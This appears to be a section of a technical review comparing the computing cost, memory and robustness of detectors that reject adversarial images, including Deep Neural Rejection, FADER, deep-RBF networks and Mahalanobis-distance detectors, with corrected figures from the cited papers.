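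Several recent detectors spend their time on extra runs of a network. The vision-language detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far puts each image and three slightly altered copies through the image encoder, so it needs four encoder runs where an ordinary prediction needs one. The small classifier that produces the final score adds little. Yun and colleagues compared four detectors for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

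| Detector | Operations per image | Size relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 billion | 22.0× |
| BEYOND (compares altered copies using a separate pretrained network) | 0.72 billion | 11.9× |
| Latent Neighborhood Graph | 0.29 billion | 4.8× |
| Yun and colleagues | 0.49 billion | 1.5× |

The graph-based detector needs the least arithmetic, but it is more than three times the size of Yun and colleagues' detector. Which one is easier to run depends on whether the device is short of memory or computing power.

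*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports a much smaller overhead of about 28.5% for a detector attached to a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10. The network takes 0.47 ms per image on a CPU, and the detector's own steps add about 0.13 ms. However, the detector also needs the outputs of additional models. The 28.5% covers only the added delay, because it assumes that these models run at the same time as the classifier. One additional model as slow as the classifier would bring the total computation to about 2.3 times that of the classifier alone.

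Some detectors test a group of inputs together. *USAD* (2026) compares such detectors using groups of 50 inputs and 50 reference examples. The SAMMD detector took 0.024 seconds per group on CIFAR-10 and 0.097 seconds on ImageNet, while VD took almost the same time on both datasets. VD had the least overhead, but under one adaptive attack it detected only 18.6% of attacked groups, compared with 81.8% for the slower USAD detector.

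### Costs of building and rebuilding

Some detectors need attacked images for training, and generating them takes a lot of computation. An attack with 40 steps runs the network forwards and backwards 40 times per image, which is about as much work as training on the same images for 40 epochs (complete passes through the data). For comparison, Crecchi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 75 epochs. The developer may also have to generate new images for each kind of attack that the detector should recognise. Deep Neural Rejection does not need attacked images for training, which Sotgiu describes as an advantage over similar detectors.

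Deep Neural Rejection still takes work to set up. For each layer, Crecchi and colleagues searched for the best values of γ and of a second setting, C, which controls the penalty for training errors. If they tried every power of ten in the ranges they list, they tested 35 combinations. Testing each on three splits of the data would take 105 rounds of training per layer, with ten support vector machines trained in each round. Training also slows as the number of support vectors grows.

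The developer has to redo much of this work whenever they retrain the network, because the stored activations come from the old version. They have to run the reference images through the new network, refit the detector, and choose a new threshold. Adapting an existing detector can avoid some of this work but has its own drawbacks.

The threshold can become wrong when the images change, even if the network stays the same. Yun and colleagues set a threshold to reject 5% of 5,000 clean images, and it rejected 5.58% of another 5,000 from the same source. When the kind of clean image changed severely, the old threshold could reject far too many. Recalibrating on clean images from the new setting brought the false rejection rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases tested, but someone has to collect representative clean images after every such change.

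### What false rejections cost

Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector rejects 90% of the attacks and 10% of the clean images, the rate Crecchi and colleagues chose.

| | Received | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 999,000 | 99,900 | 899,100 |
| Attacked images | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Only 0.9% of the 100,800 rejected images are attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share to just 1%, or 1,000 of 100,900 rejected images.

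If a person spends 30 seconds on each rejected image, the daily review takes 840 hours, or the full working day of 105 people. At the speed measured on CIFAR-10, Deep Neural Rejection would add about 52 minutes of computing time per day. For this service, rejecting fewer clean images would therefore save far more time than speeding up the detector. Detector speed matters more if rejection triggers a quick, automatic step, such as a second sensor reading.

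Yun and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of the whole system when a share p of inputs are attacks:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy counts only clean images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Suppose the network alone is right on 92% of clean images and never on attacked ones. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks (p = 0.001), its overall accuracy is 91.9%. If a detector stops 90% of attacks but also rejects 10% of clean images, at the same rate whether the network labels them correctly or not, clean accuracy and overall accuracy both drop to about 82.8%. By this measure, the detector is worth using only if more than about 9% of inputs are attacks.

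The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in security. The detector stops 900 attacks but makes 99,900 false rejections, so it reduces total harm if a successful attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a false rejection. That could easily be true for a system that controls access to bank accounts, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

At a stricter false rejection rate of 1%, the service would reject 9,990 clean images a day. If the detector still caught 90% of attacks, about 8% of all rejected images would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Lowering the rate lets more attacks through, so a detector needs to separate clean and attacked images very well to work at that setting.

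## Replacing stored examples with a few learned prototypes

The designer of a support vector machine can't directly choose how many training examples it keeps, so can't directly set the size of a detector that uses one. In FADER (Fast Adversarial Example Rejection), Crecchi and colleagues replace every support vector machine in Neural Rejection and Deep Neural Rejection with an RBF network, whose number of prototypes the designer fixes before training. According to their abstract, this reduces the number of prototypes by a factor of up to 82 with no loss of accuracy on clean or attacked images. Their measurements largely support this for Neural Rejection. Compressed Deep Neural Rejection still takes three to four times as long to run as the undefended network, and on two of the three datasets it is easier to fool than the uncompressed version.

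### From stored examples to learned centres

Both kinds of detector score a class with a sum of RBF kernels. For the support vector machine, the sum is

f(z) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b

and for the RBF network it is

f(z) = Σ βᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − μᵢ‖²) + b

| | Support vector machine | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prototypes | Results from training | Set by the designer |
| Position of each prototype | A training example (zᵢ) | Any point, learned (μᵢ) |
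| Kernel width | One γ for all, found by search | One γᵢ per prototype, learned |
| Weights and bias | Learned | Learned |

Crecchi and colleagues print both formulas with a sign function around the sum, which would reduce each score to a yes or a no, but the rejection threshold has to be compared with the sum itself.

Training can move a prototype because the score changes smoothly with the prototype's position. The slope of the score with respect to μᵢ is

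2βᵢγᵢ(z − μᵢ) exp(−γᵢ‖z − μᵢ‖²)

which points from the prototype towards the input when βᵢ is positive. If a training image of a dog gets too low a "dog" score, a training step moves the prototypes with positive "dog" weights a little closer to that image, and adjusts their widths and weights too. The last factor in the slope is the kernel itself, so an image far from a prototype hardly moves it. A prototype that starts far from all the data may never become useful.

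One wide kernel can replace several narrow ones. Suppose five training images of dogs lie on a straight line in activation space, 5 units apart, and each has a kernel with a weight of 1 and γ = 0.01. A single prototype at the middle image, with a weight of 3.4 and γ = 0.0045, gives similar scores along the line.

| Distance from the middle dog | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stored examples, along the line | 3.29 | 2.27 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
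| One prototype, in any direction | 3.40 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Five stored examples, at right angles to the line | 3.29 | 1.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The match fails to the side of the line, because each kernel has the same width in every direction. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector with the five stored examples rejects an input 20 units to the side, but a detector with the single prototype accepts it. A detector with too few prototypes can therefore accept attacked images that lie beside the training data, even if every clean image still gets the right label.

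Crecchi and colleagues illustrate the method with two-dimensional points from three classes. The support vector machine keeps 34 training points. An RBF network also separates the classes with three prototypes, the fewest that enclose each class properly. Both can reject 10% of the points, with a threshold of 0.67 for the support vector machine and 0.86 for the RBF network. The example suits the method well because one round region is enough for each class. Activations in 512 or 4,096 dimensions may instead form several clusters per class, or long thin ones.

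### Choosing the size and training the network

Crecchi and colleagues used as few prototypes as they could while keeping accuracy on clean test images close to the original's. For Neural Rejection, they used 10 prototypes on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet10. Each dataset has ten classes, so this is one, ten and five prototypes per class.

Clean accuracy is a weak guide to how small a detector can safely be. It measures how often the detector labels ordinary images correctly, but gives almost no information about the empty regions of activation space where the detector should reject attacked images. The paper also reports only one size per detector, so it doesn't show how accuracy under attack changes with the number of prototypes.

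They trained the RBF networks for 250 epochs with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each run used the same 10,000 training images as the support vector machines, none of them attacked. The threshold again rejects 10% of clean images. The paper doesn't give the loss function or the prototypes' starting positions, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

Using RBF networks for both the layer detectors and the combiner would also make it possible to train them together, since gradients pass through all of them. Crecchi and colleagues consider separate training a weakness of earlier detectors, but they don't say whether they trained their own layer detectors and combiner together.

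Fixing the number of prototypes in advance stops memory from growing with the training set. If the compressed Deep Neural Rejection detector for CIFAR-10 used 50,000 training images and needed no extra prototypes, it would still take 22 MB, while the original would take about 1.6 GB. Memory still grows with the number of classes, because each class needs at least one prototype nearby. With five prototypes per class, a single-layer detector for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would store 5,000 prototypes of 4,096 numbers each, or about 164 MB.

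### Prototypes and memory

The table gives the journal version's figures, with the errors in its totals corrected.

| Images | Detector | Prototypes, original | Prototypes, compressed | Reduction | Memory, original | Memory, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural Rejection | 736 | 10 | 74× | 188 KB | 3 KB |
| MNIST | Deep Neural Rejection | 14,567 | 560 | 26× | 43 MB | 4 MB |
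| CIFAR-10 | Neural Rejection | 5,257 | 100 | 53× | 22 MB | 410 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 25,555 | 1,000 | 26× | 311 MB | 22 MB |
| ImageNet10 | Neural Rejection | 4,103 | 50 | 82× | 134 MB | 2 MB |
| ImageNet10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 18,957 | 550 | 34× | 571 MB | 16 MB |

The printed totals for the original Deep Neural Rejection are too low on MNIST and ImageNet10. The MNIST total of 11,527 omits the first and last monitored layers, and the ImageNet10 total of 14,854 omits the last. The paper therefore reports reductions of 20 and 27 times, but its own counts imply 26 and 34. The printed CIFAR-10 reduction of 28 times is too high. It matches the total of 900 compressed prototypes in the preprint by Crecchi and colleagues. The journal version corrected that total to 1,000 but did not update the ratio.

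The largest error is in the memory figure. The journal version gives 6 MB for compressed Deep Neural Rejection on ImageNet10, but the detector's three layers have 500 prototypes in total, each with 4,096 numbers, which take 16.4 MB at 8 bytes per number. The compressed detector is therefore about 35 times smaller than the original, not 95 times as the printed figures imply. Sotgiu's 2023 thesis repeats the 6 MB figure and the wrong totals.

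Compression removed 96% of Deep Neural Rejection's prototypes on CIFAR-10 but reduced its memory use only by a factor of 14. The largest proportional cut was to the combiner, which went from 10,000 prototypes to 100 but had used less than 1% of the memory. The pooling layer, which had used most of the memory, went from 7,198 prototypes to 500. It still uses about three-quarters of the compressed detector's memory, so any further saving would have to come mainly from that layer.

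### Why the speed-up is smaller

The times below are for 5,000 images and include running the network. The last two columns subtract the undefended network's time, which is 557 ms on MNIST, 1,214 ms on CIFAR-10 and 15,453 ms on ImageNet10.

| Images | Detector | Original | Compressed | Speed-up | Added time, original | Added time, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural Rejection | 667 ms | 568 ms | 1.17× | 110 ms | 11 ms |
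| MNIST | Deep Neural Rejection | 5,281 ms | 2,053 ms | 2.57× | 4,724 ms | 1,496 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Rejection | 2,575 ms | 1,263 ms | 2.04× | 1,361 ms | 49 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 16,927 ms | 4,891 ms | 3.46× | 15,713 ms | 3,677 ms |
| ImageNet10 | Neural Rejection | 20,543 ms | 15,843 ms | 1.30× | 5,090 ms | 390 ms |
| ImageNet10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 73,336 ms | 50,069 ms | 1.46× | 57,883 ms | 34,616 ms |

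On CIFAR-10, using about 50 times fewer prototypes cuts the detector's running time in Neural Rejection from 1,361 ms to 49 ms, a factor of about 28. The detector then adds just 4% to the network's running time. The whole system is only about twice as fast (the paper reports 2.03 times), because the image still has to pass through the network. Even if the detector took no time, the system would be only 2.12 times as fast as the original.

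For Neural Rejection, only the CIFAR-10 figure for the compressed detector's added time is reliable. On ImageNet10, the detector appears to add 390 ms, but its total time varied between runs with a standard deviation of 639 ms. On MNIST, the 11 ms difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. On both datasets, the added time is too small to measure precisely this way.

Deep Neural Rejection benefits much less. On CIFAR-10 it stores 14 times fewer numbers, but its added time falls only by a factor of 4.3. On ImageNet10 it stores 35 times fewer, but its added time falls by only 40%. Most of the remaining time must go to something other than computing distances.

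A likely cause is that the software runs the whole network once for each of the three monitored layers. Crecchi and colleagues ran their experiments with secml, a Python library for testing attacks and defences. Its detector module, Sotgiu's *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.reject.c_classifier_dnr*, scores each layer separately, and each layer detector gets its own activations through Melis and Sotgiu's *Source code for secml.ml.features.normalization.c_normalizer_dnn*. Each time, the code in Pintor's *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.pytorch.c_classifier_pytorch* loads the images, runs the whole network and copies the result to the CPU.

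This is an inference, since these modules don't include FADER's own code and the experiments may have used a different version. The timings fit it fairly well, though. The table subtracts three network passes from each total for Deep Neural Rejection.

| Images | Three passes | Remainder, original | Remainder, compressed | Reduction in remainder | Reduction in stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
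| MNIST | 1,671 ms | 3,610 ms | 382 ms | 9.5× | 9.8× |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,642 ms | 13,285 ms | 1,249 ms | 10.6× | 14.3× |
| ImageNet10 | 46,359 ms | 26,977 ms | 3,710 ms | 7.3× | 34.8× |

On MNIST, the remaining time falls almost exactly as much as the amount of stored data. On ImageNet10 it still falls much less, so repeated passes can't be the whole explanation there. But they would also account for most of the unexplained extra time that the original Deep Neural Rejection takes on ImageNet10. With three passes subtracted, Deep Neural Rejection adds 5.3 times as much time as Neural Rejection instead of 11.4 times, which is much closer to the 4.2-fold difference in how many numbers the two methods store.

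If the inference is right, the developer could cut the compressed detector's time on CIFAR-10 from 4.9 to about 2.5 seconds by reading all three layers in one pass. Pintor's module already has a function that does this when given a list of layers. The change would not affect the detector's decisions.

### Accuracy on clean images

| Images | Detector | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural Rejection | 0.984 | 0.985 |
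| MNIST | Deep Neural Rejection | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Rejection | 0.915 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 0.913 | 0.892 |
| ImageNet10 | Neural Rejection | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet10 | Deep Neural Rejection | 0.894 | 0.874 |

Compression lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points in these tests, and it makes Deep Neural Rejection more accurate on MNIST. The original version scored below the simpler Neural Rejection on that dataset, so its support vector machines may have been a poor fit. The ImageNet10 figures come from only 500 test images, so a two-point difference is ten images.

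These numbers overstate how often the whole system gives a correct answer. Seven of the twelve are above 0.90, which would be impossible if the rejected 10% of clean images counted as errors. Sotgiu writes that rejections count as errors when there is no attack, but the team can't have calculated these figures that way.

If the scores measure accuracy before any rejection, the share of clean images that a detector both accepts and labels correctly depends on how many of the rejected images it would have labelled wrongly. For compressed Deep Neural Rejection on CIFAR-10, that share would lie between 79.2% and 89.2%. The comparison between the original and compressed detectors could also change on this measure, since two detectors with the same accuracy before rejection can reject different images.

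### Accuracy under attack

Crecchi and colleagues attacked the compressed detectors with the same white-box method and the same budgets as the originals.

| Images | Neural Rejection, original | Neural Rejection, compressed | Deep Neural Rejection, original | Deep Neural Rejection, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet10 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

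Neural Rejection loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, which is within the error expected from 1,000 test images. Deep Neural Rejection loses nine points on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, far more than chance would explain. The abstract's claim that accuracy on adversarial data is not sacrificed is therefore wrong for Deep Neural Rejection on two of the three datasets.

The loss removes most of the benefit of monitoring several layers. On MNIST, the extra layers put the original Deep Neural Rejection 11 points ahead of Neural Rejection, but the compressed versions differ by only three points. On CIFAR-10, compressed Deep Neural Rejection scores 0.45, slightly less than the 0.48 that the undefended network would get by rejecting a tenth of images at random. It uses as much memory as the original Neural Rejection detector and takes nearly twice as long, with no gain in accuracy. It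 is clearly worth running only on ImageNet10, where it beats compressed Neural Rejection by 15 points but takes about three times as long.

Part of the loss in accuracy may be because the original Deep Neural Rejection is harder to attack. Under standard PGD, without the variable step size, the original scored 1.00 on MNIST and 0.95 on CIFAR-10, while the compressed version scored 0.74 and 0.40. The better attack lowered the original's accuracy to 0.71 and 0.53, and a still better one might lower it further. The gap between the two versions could shrink if both faced an equally effective attack.

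On CIFAR-10, standard PGD was the stronger of the two attacks against both compressed detectors. Using each detector's lower score across the two attacks, the original Neural Rejection would score 0.43 and the compressed version 0.40, so compression might slightly weaken even the single-layer detector. The original Deep Neural Rejection would stay at 0.53, but the compressed version would fall to 0.40, widening the gap between them to 13 points.

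The smaller combiner is another plausible cause. It shrinks from 9,152 prototypes to 10 on MNIST and from 10,000 to 100 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet10, where accuracy under attack didn't change, it shrinks less, from 1,535 to 50. Ten prototypes may be too few to define which patterns of scores across the layers are normal. Keeping all 10,000 on CIFAR-10 would raise the compressed detector's memory only from about 22 to 24 MB. Crecchi and colleagues don't test this, but the experiment would take few resources.

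Learned widths could also weaken rejection. With γ fixed at 0.01, a kernel is almost zero at a distance of 30. If training lowers a prototype's γᵢ to 0.0001, the kernel at that distance is still 0.91. The detector can still reject inputs that are far enough away, but an attacker may not need to move an input that far. Training on clean images alone does little to keep the network's scores low where there is no data.

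The results of the unaware attacks on MNIST are consistent with this concern. Accuracy rose once the attacks were large enough to push images beyond the training data, both for the two versions of Neural Rejection and for the original Deep Neural Rejection. Crecchi and colleagues don't report this rise for compressed Deep Neural Rejection. To make the compressed detectors perform better under attack, they suggest penalising steep gradients during training, so that a small change to the image changes the scores less.

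### Putting the prototypes inside the classifier

FADER attaches its prototypes to a trained network. A deep RBF network uses them as its output layer, so a single network both classifies and rejects. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) traces the design to LeNet-5, an early digit classifier by LeCun and colleagues, and describes its main advantage as "rejection by lack of data", a term from Bottou and Vapnik. With a rejection threshold, the paper's networks resisted several attacks and lost little classification accuracy. Relatively few adversarial examples transferred between these networks and ordinary convolutional ones, which makes it harder to attack a deep RBF network with examples crafted on an ordinary network.

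Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this design to steer a small model car. Their network has one learned prototype Wₖ per class and measures the squared distance from the image's features f(x) to each one:

φₖ = ‖f(x) − Wₖ‖²

The class with the smallest distance wins. For an image of class y, the training loss is

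φ_y + Σ log(1 + exp(λ − φⱼ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes j and λ is a positive constant. The first term pulls the image's features towards the right prototype, and the second pushes them away from the others. The unnormalised probability that the image belongs to no class is

P(reject) = 1 / Π (1 + exp(λ − φⱼ))

where the product runs over all classes. Take three classes and λ = 4. An image with squared distances of 0.5, 9 and 10 gets a rejection score of about 0.03, while its nearest class scores about 0.60. An image with a squared distance of 9 to every prototype gets a rejection score of about 0.98.

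This loss also changes the features that are compared with the prototypes, which FADER does not do, so one prototype per class is more likely to be enough. However, the developer has to retrain the classifier, and Burruss and colleagues found the RBF layer hard to train. They limited each feature to values between −1 and 1 and started the prototypes at random points in the same range, so the prototypes don't start far from the data.

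The car had to choose among ten steering directions, and the attack was a black line laid across the track. This is a physical change to the scene with no small pixel budget, made without regard to the detector. In 12 runs with an ordinary network, the car left the track eight times. With the RBF network it left twice and stopped safely seven times. (The paper's results table has the two networks swapped, judging by its text.)

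Without a separate threshold, the RBF network rejected 25% of 908 clean images. Burruss and colleagues then had it reject an image only if the rejection score was at least 0.6. On the same clean images plus 120 attacked ones, the network caught 90.8% of the attacked images, and 96.4% of the images it flagged were attacked. That works out to about four false rejections, or 0.4% of the clean images. They chose the threshold after looking at these images, so the false rejection rate on new images would probably be higher.

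The combined RBF network took 44 ms per image and 1.1 GB of memory. The ordinary steering network took 65.4 ms and 2.0 GB, and a separate autoencoder to detect anomalies took another 53 ms and 3.6 GB. Burruss and colleagues report a 62.8% saving in time over the autoencoder, but that figure compares the RBF network with the autoencoder and steering network run one after the other. The saving over the autoencoder alone is 17%. Some of the gain comes from removing the steering network's fully connected layers, which a developer could try without adding prototypes.

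## Other ways to make detection cheaper

FADER's learned prototypes make a detector much smaller, but the developer has to train them, and 500 of them still take 16 MB at a layer with 4,096 activations. Averaging the activations of each class gives a simpler summary and takes one pass through the training data. A developer can also keep the training examples but search them faster or store them in less memory, run the full detector on only some inputs, or look for a different sign of attack.

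### Class averages

An average gives the centre of a class but not its shape. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore also measure how activations spread around the averages. Their Mahalanobis detector computes a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share. The matrix records how much each activation varies around the class means and how pairs of activations vary together. An input with activations z gets the score

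M(z) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Suppose a layer has two unrelated activations, and within a class the first typically varies by 10 and the second by 1. An input that differs from the average dog by 10 in the first activation has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 10 in the second activation instead, the squared distance is 100.

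The detector computes this score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images sets the weights. The table compares the detector with local intrinsic dimensionality on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using the area under the ROC curve. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a class boundary.

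| Attack | Dimensionality, trained on same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on same attack | Dimensionality, trained on fast gradient sign | Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Basic iterative | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

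According to the paper's introduction, the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks caught rises from 82.9% to 95.8% with 95% of clean images still accepted. The results table lists almost the same numbers as areas under the curve, and other researchers who later reran the experiment also got areas of 83.0% and 95.9%. The introduction's figures are therefore probably areas under the curve rather than detection rates, which could be considerably lower.

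### What a covariance matrix costs

A covariance matrix for d activations has d × d entries, so it takes as much memory as d prototypes. At the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, with 512 activations and ten classes, the detector stores the equivalent of 522 prototypes, or 2.1 MB at 8 bytes per number. The support vector machines in Neural Rejection need 22 MB at the same layer, and FADER's 100 learned prototypes need 0.4 MB.

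At the pooling layer, with 4,096 activations, the matrix and the means take 135 MB. That is only 43% less than the 236 MB of support vectors they would replace, and eight times as much memory as FADER's prototypes take. At the network's first layer, with 65,536 activations, the matrix alone would take 34 GB.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging each convolutional filter's activations over all the positions in the image where the layer applies it. The first layer has 64 filters, so its 65,536 activations become 64 averages and the matrix shrinks to 4,096 entries. These averages don't record where in the image a filter responded, so if an attack raises a filter's response in one corner and lowers it equally in another, that filter's average doesn't change.

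A developer can reduce the arithmetic by multiplying the class means by a suitable matrix in advance. Once a new input is multiplied by the same matrix, its Mahalanobis distance to each class mean becomes an ordinary straight-line distance. For an input with d activations, the matrix multiplication takes d² steps, and each class adds d more. With 512 activations and ten classes, that is about 267,000 multiplications per input.

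An optional adjustment to the input costs much more. Before computing the final score at a layer, the detector moves every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class:

x̂ = x − η · sign(∇ₓ distance)

where η is a small constant. This is the fast gradient sign step, used to make an input look more normal. The detector needs a backward pass to find the direction and another forward pass to compute the new score, and it repeats both for every layer it monitors. Monitoring five layers can take five extra passes each way, although those for early layers are shorter. These passes probably account for much of the 141 ms per image that *Provable Adversarial Detection* measured for this detector.

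Lee and colleagues tested what each addition contributes by running the CIFAR-10 network on house-number images from SVHN, which are unfamiliar but not adversarial.

| Layers | Input adjustment | House numbers caught, 95% of clean images passed | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | No | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Last only | Yes | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Several | No | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Several | Yes | 96.4% | 99.1% |

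Reading several layers helps nearly as much as the adjustment, and the network has already computed those layers' activations. A developer short of time could therefore skip the adjustment and lose about five percentage points on this test.

### Why the class averages matter less than the spread

The detector's justification comes from a link between bell-shaped distributions and a network's final layer. If every class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance, the part of the log-probability that depends on z is

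−½(z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z

The first two terms on the right are a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, like the class scores a network's final layer computes. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues infer that the activations of a trained network may have such distributions, though other distributions could lead to the same final layer.

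Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider it implausible that all classes share one covariance and think the detector works for another reason. They replaced the class averages with one average for all training images. On Carlini-Wagner attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. Most other results were also close, but on DeepFool attacks against a CIFAR-100 ResNet the area fell from 85.3% to 73.5%.

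With ten classes and 512 activations, dropping the class averages saves under 2% of the memory. With 1,000 classes it would save about two-thirds.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that shrinking the matrix by keeping only the directions most useful for classification can discard information needed for detection. They split the 512-dimensional activation space into the nine directions in which training images vary most and the 503 in which they vary least. The first nine alone gave 94.1% accuracy in classifying CIFAR-10 images, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But for detecting house numbers, the nine gave an area of 88.1%, slightly worse than plain straight-line distance, and the other 503 gave 94.1%, as good as the full detector.

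### Searching fewer stored examples

Nearest-neighbour detectors can keep all their examples without measuring the distance to most of them. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which works because similar examples are more likely to get the same code.

A simple version for cosine similarity draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane an example lies on. Two examples at an angle θ fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180°. Suppose a code uses ten planes and the detector keeps 20 tables, each with its own planes.

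| Angle between input and example | Chance of matching in one table | Chance of matching in at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18° | 35% | 99.98% |
| 45° | 5.6% | 69% |
| 90° | 0.1% | 1.9% |

If nearly all of 50,000 stored examples are at right angles to the input, about 970 of them match by chance. Computing the codes takes as much work as 200 comparisons, so the detector does the equivalent of fewer than 1,200 comparisons instead of 50,000. Papernot and McDaniel's method is more elaborate and adapts its codes to the data.

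The table also shows that the search is least reliable for inputs that resemble no training example, which are often the inputs a detector should reject. When an input's nearest neighbours are 45° away, the search misses almost a third of them. A search that returns too few neighbours is therefore a sign of an anomaly, and the developer should decide in advance how to score it.

Graph-based search is more recent and is common in large search systems. It links each stored example to some of its neighbours, then follows the links towards the input. It also requires fewer distance calculations but keeps the stored activations.

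Ma and colleagues estimate local intrinsic dimensionality from random batches of 100 images instead of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, each batch is 1/500 the size of the training set. They argue that the estimator still applies because distances to a random sample follow the same distribution as distances to the whole set.

Searching a sample of 100 images instead of all 50,000 widens the neighbourhoods, because the nearest 20 in the sample cover about the same region as the nearest 10,000 in the full set. If the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power m, where m is the dimension of the data, this region has 500^(1/m) times the radius of the one that holds the nearest 20 in the full set. The ratio is about 22 for m = 2 and 1.9 for m = 10, so the approximation does less damage in high-dimensional data.

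A fixed batch saves memory because the detector stores only 100 examples per layer. If the detector draws a new batch for every input, it must either store the activations of all the training images or run the network on 100 of them each time.

### Smaller numbers and fewer support vectors

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bytes, and so less precisely. Using 1 byte instead of 8 would reduce Deep Neural Rejection's 311 MB on CIFAR-10 to 39 MB. Suppose activations range from 0 to 10 and the detector rounds them to 256 levels. Each activation is then off by at most 0.02, and the distance between 512 activations and a prototype by at most 0.44. For an RBF kernel with γ = 0.01 and a distance of 10, this could lower the similarity from 0.37 to 0.34 in the worst case. Rounding errors mostly cancel out, so the typical change would be far smaller.

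Product quantisation compresses the prototypes further. The developer could divide the 512 activations into 64 groups of eight and find 256 typical patterns for each group. Each prototype is then stored as 64 pattern numbers, which take 64 bytes instead of 4,096. For a new input, the detector measures the distance from each group to its 256 patterns once, and gets the distance to any prototype by adding up 64 of these results. The stored prototypes are approximate, so the developer would have to recheck how many clean and attacked images the detector rejects.

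Pruning removes some of the support vectors. An RBF kernel is never greater than 1, so removing a support vector with weight aᵢ changes the machine's score by at most |aᵢ|. Removing 1,000 support vectors with weights of 0.0001 therefore changes the score by at most 0.1. This bound holds for every input, including attacked inputs that the developer never tested, unlike a comparison of clean accuracy before and after pruning.

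The guarantee may not allow much pruning. When classes overlap, many support vectors have the largest weight that training permits, so removing even a few could change the score a lot.

### Fewer layers and staged checks

Removing a layer saves its memory and its distance calculations. The pooling layer takes up 76% of Deep Neural Rejection's memory on CIFAR-10, so removing it would save the most memory, but it may detect attacks that the later layers miss.

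Which layers to keep depends on the detector. Ma and colleagues could separate attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones only at the last layers. Lee and colleagues often got better results from earlier layers than from the last one, including on DeepFool attacks. Their logistic regression gives a weight near zero to any layer that adds nothing, so finding the layers to drop takes little computation.

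A staged detector runs a cheap check on every input and a costly one only on doubtful inputs. If the cheap check takes time t₁, the costly one takes t₂, and a share r of inputs goes on to the second stage, then

average time = t₁ + r · t₂

Another option is to run Compressed Neural Rejection on every image and the original Deep Neural Rejection only on the doubtful ones. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the compressed version adds 49 ms and the original adds 15,713 ms. Sending the most doubtful 20% to the original would add about 3,190 ms on average, roughly a fifth of the time added by running it on everything. The device would still have to store both detectors, and a doubtful image would take slightly longer than with the original alone, which matters if every answer has a deadline.

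If the first check, which takes less compute, doesn't flag an attacked image, the image never reaches the second check. If the first check flags 95% of attacked images and the second rejects 90% of those, the system rejects 85.5% of all attacked images. The false rejection rate can't be higher than it would be if the second check ran on every image, because the system rejects a clean image only if the second check would have rejected it anyway.

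### Reusing a detector on a new network

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed GraphRectify to avoid building a new detector when the classifier changes. It keeps the part of the old detector that analyses the relations between layers, and trains new parts to translate the new network's activations. The resulting detector has an average area under the ROC curve of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for one trained from scratch on the new network.

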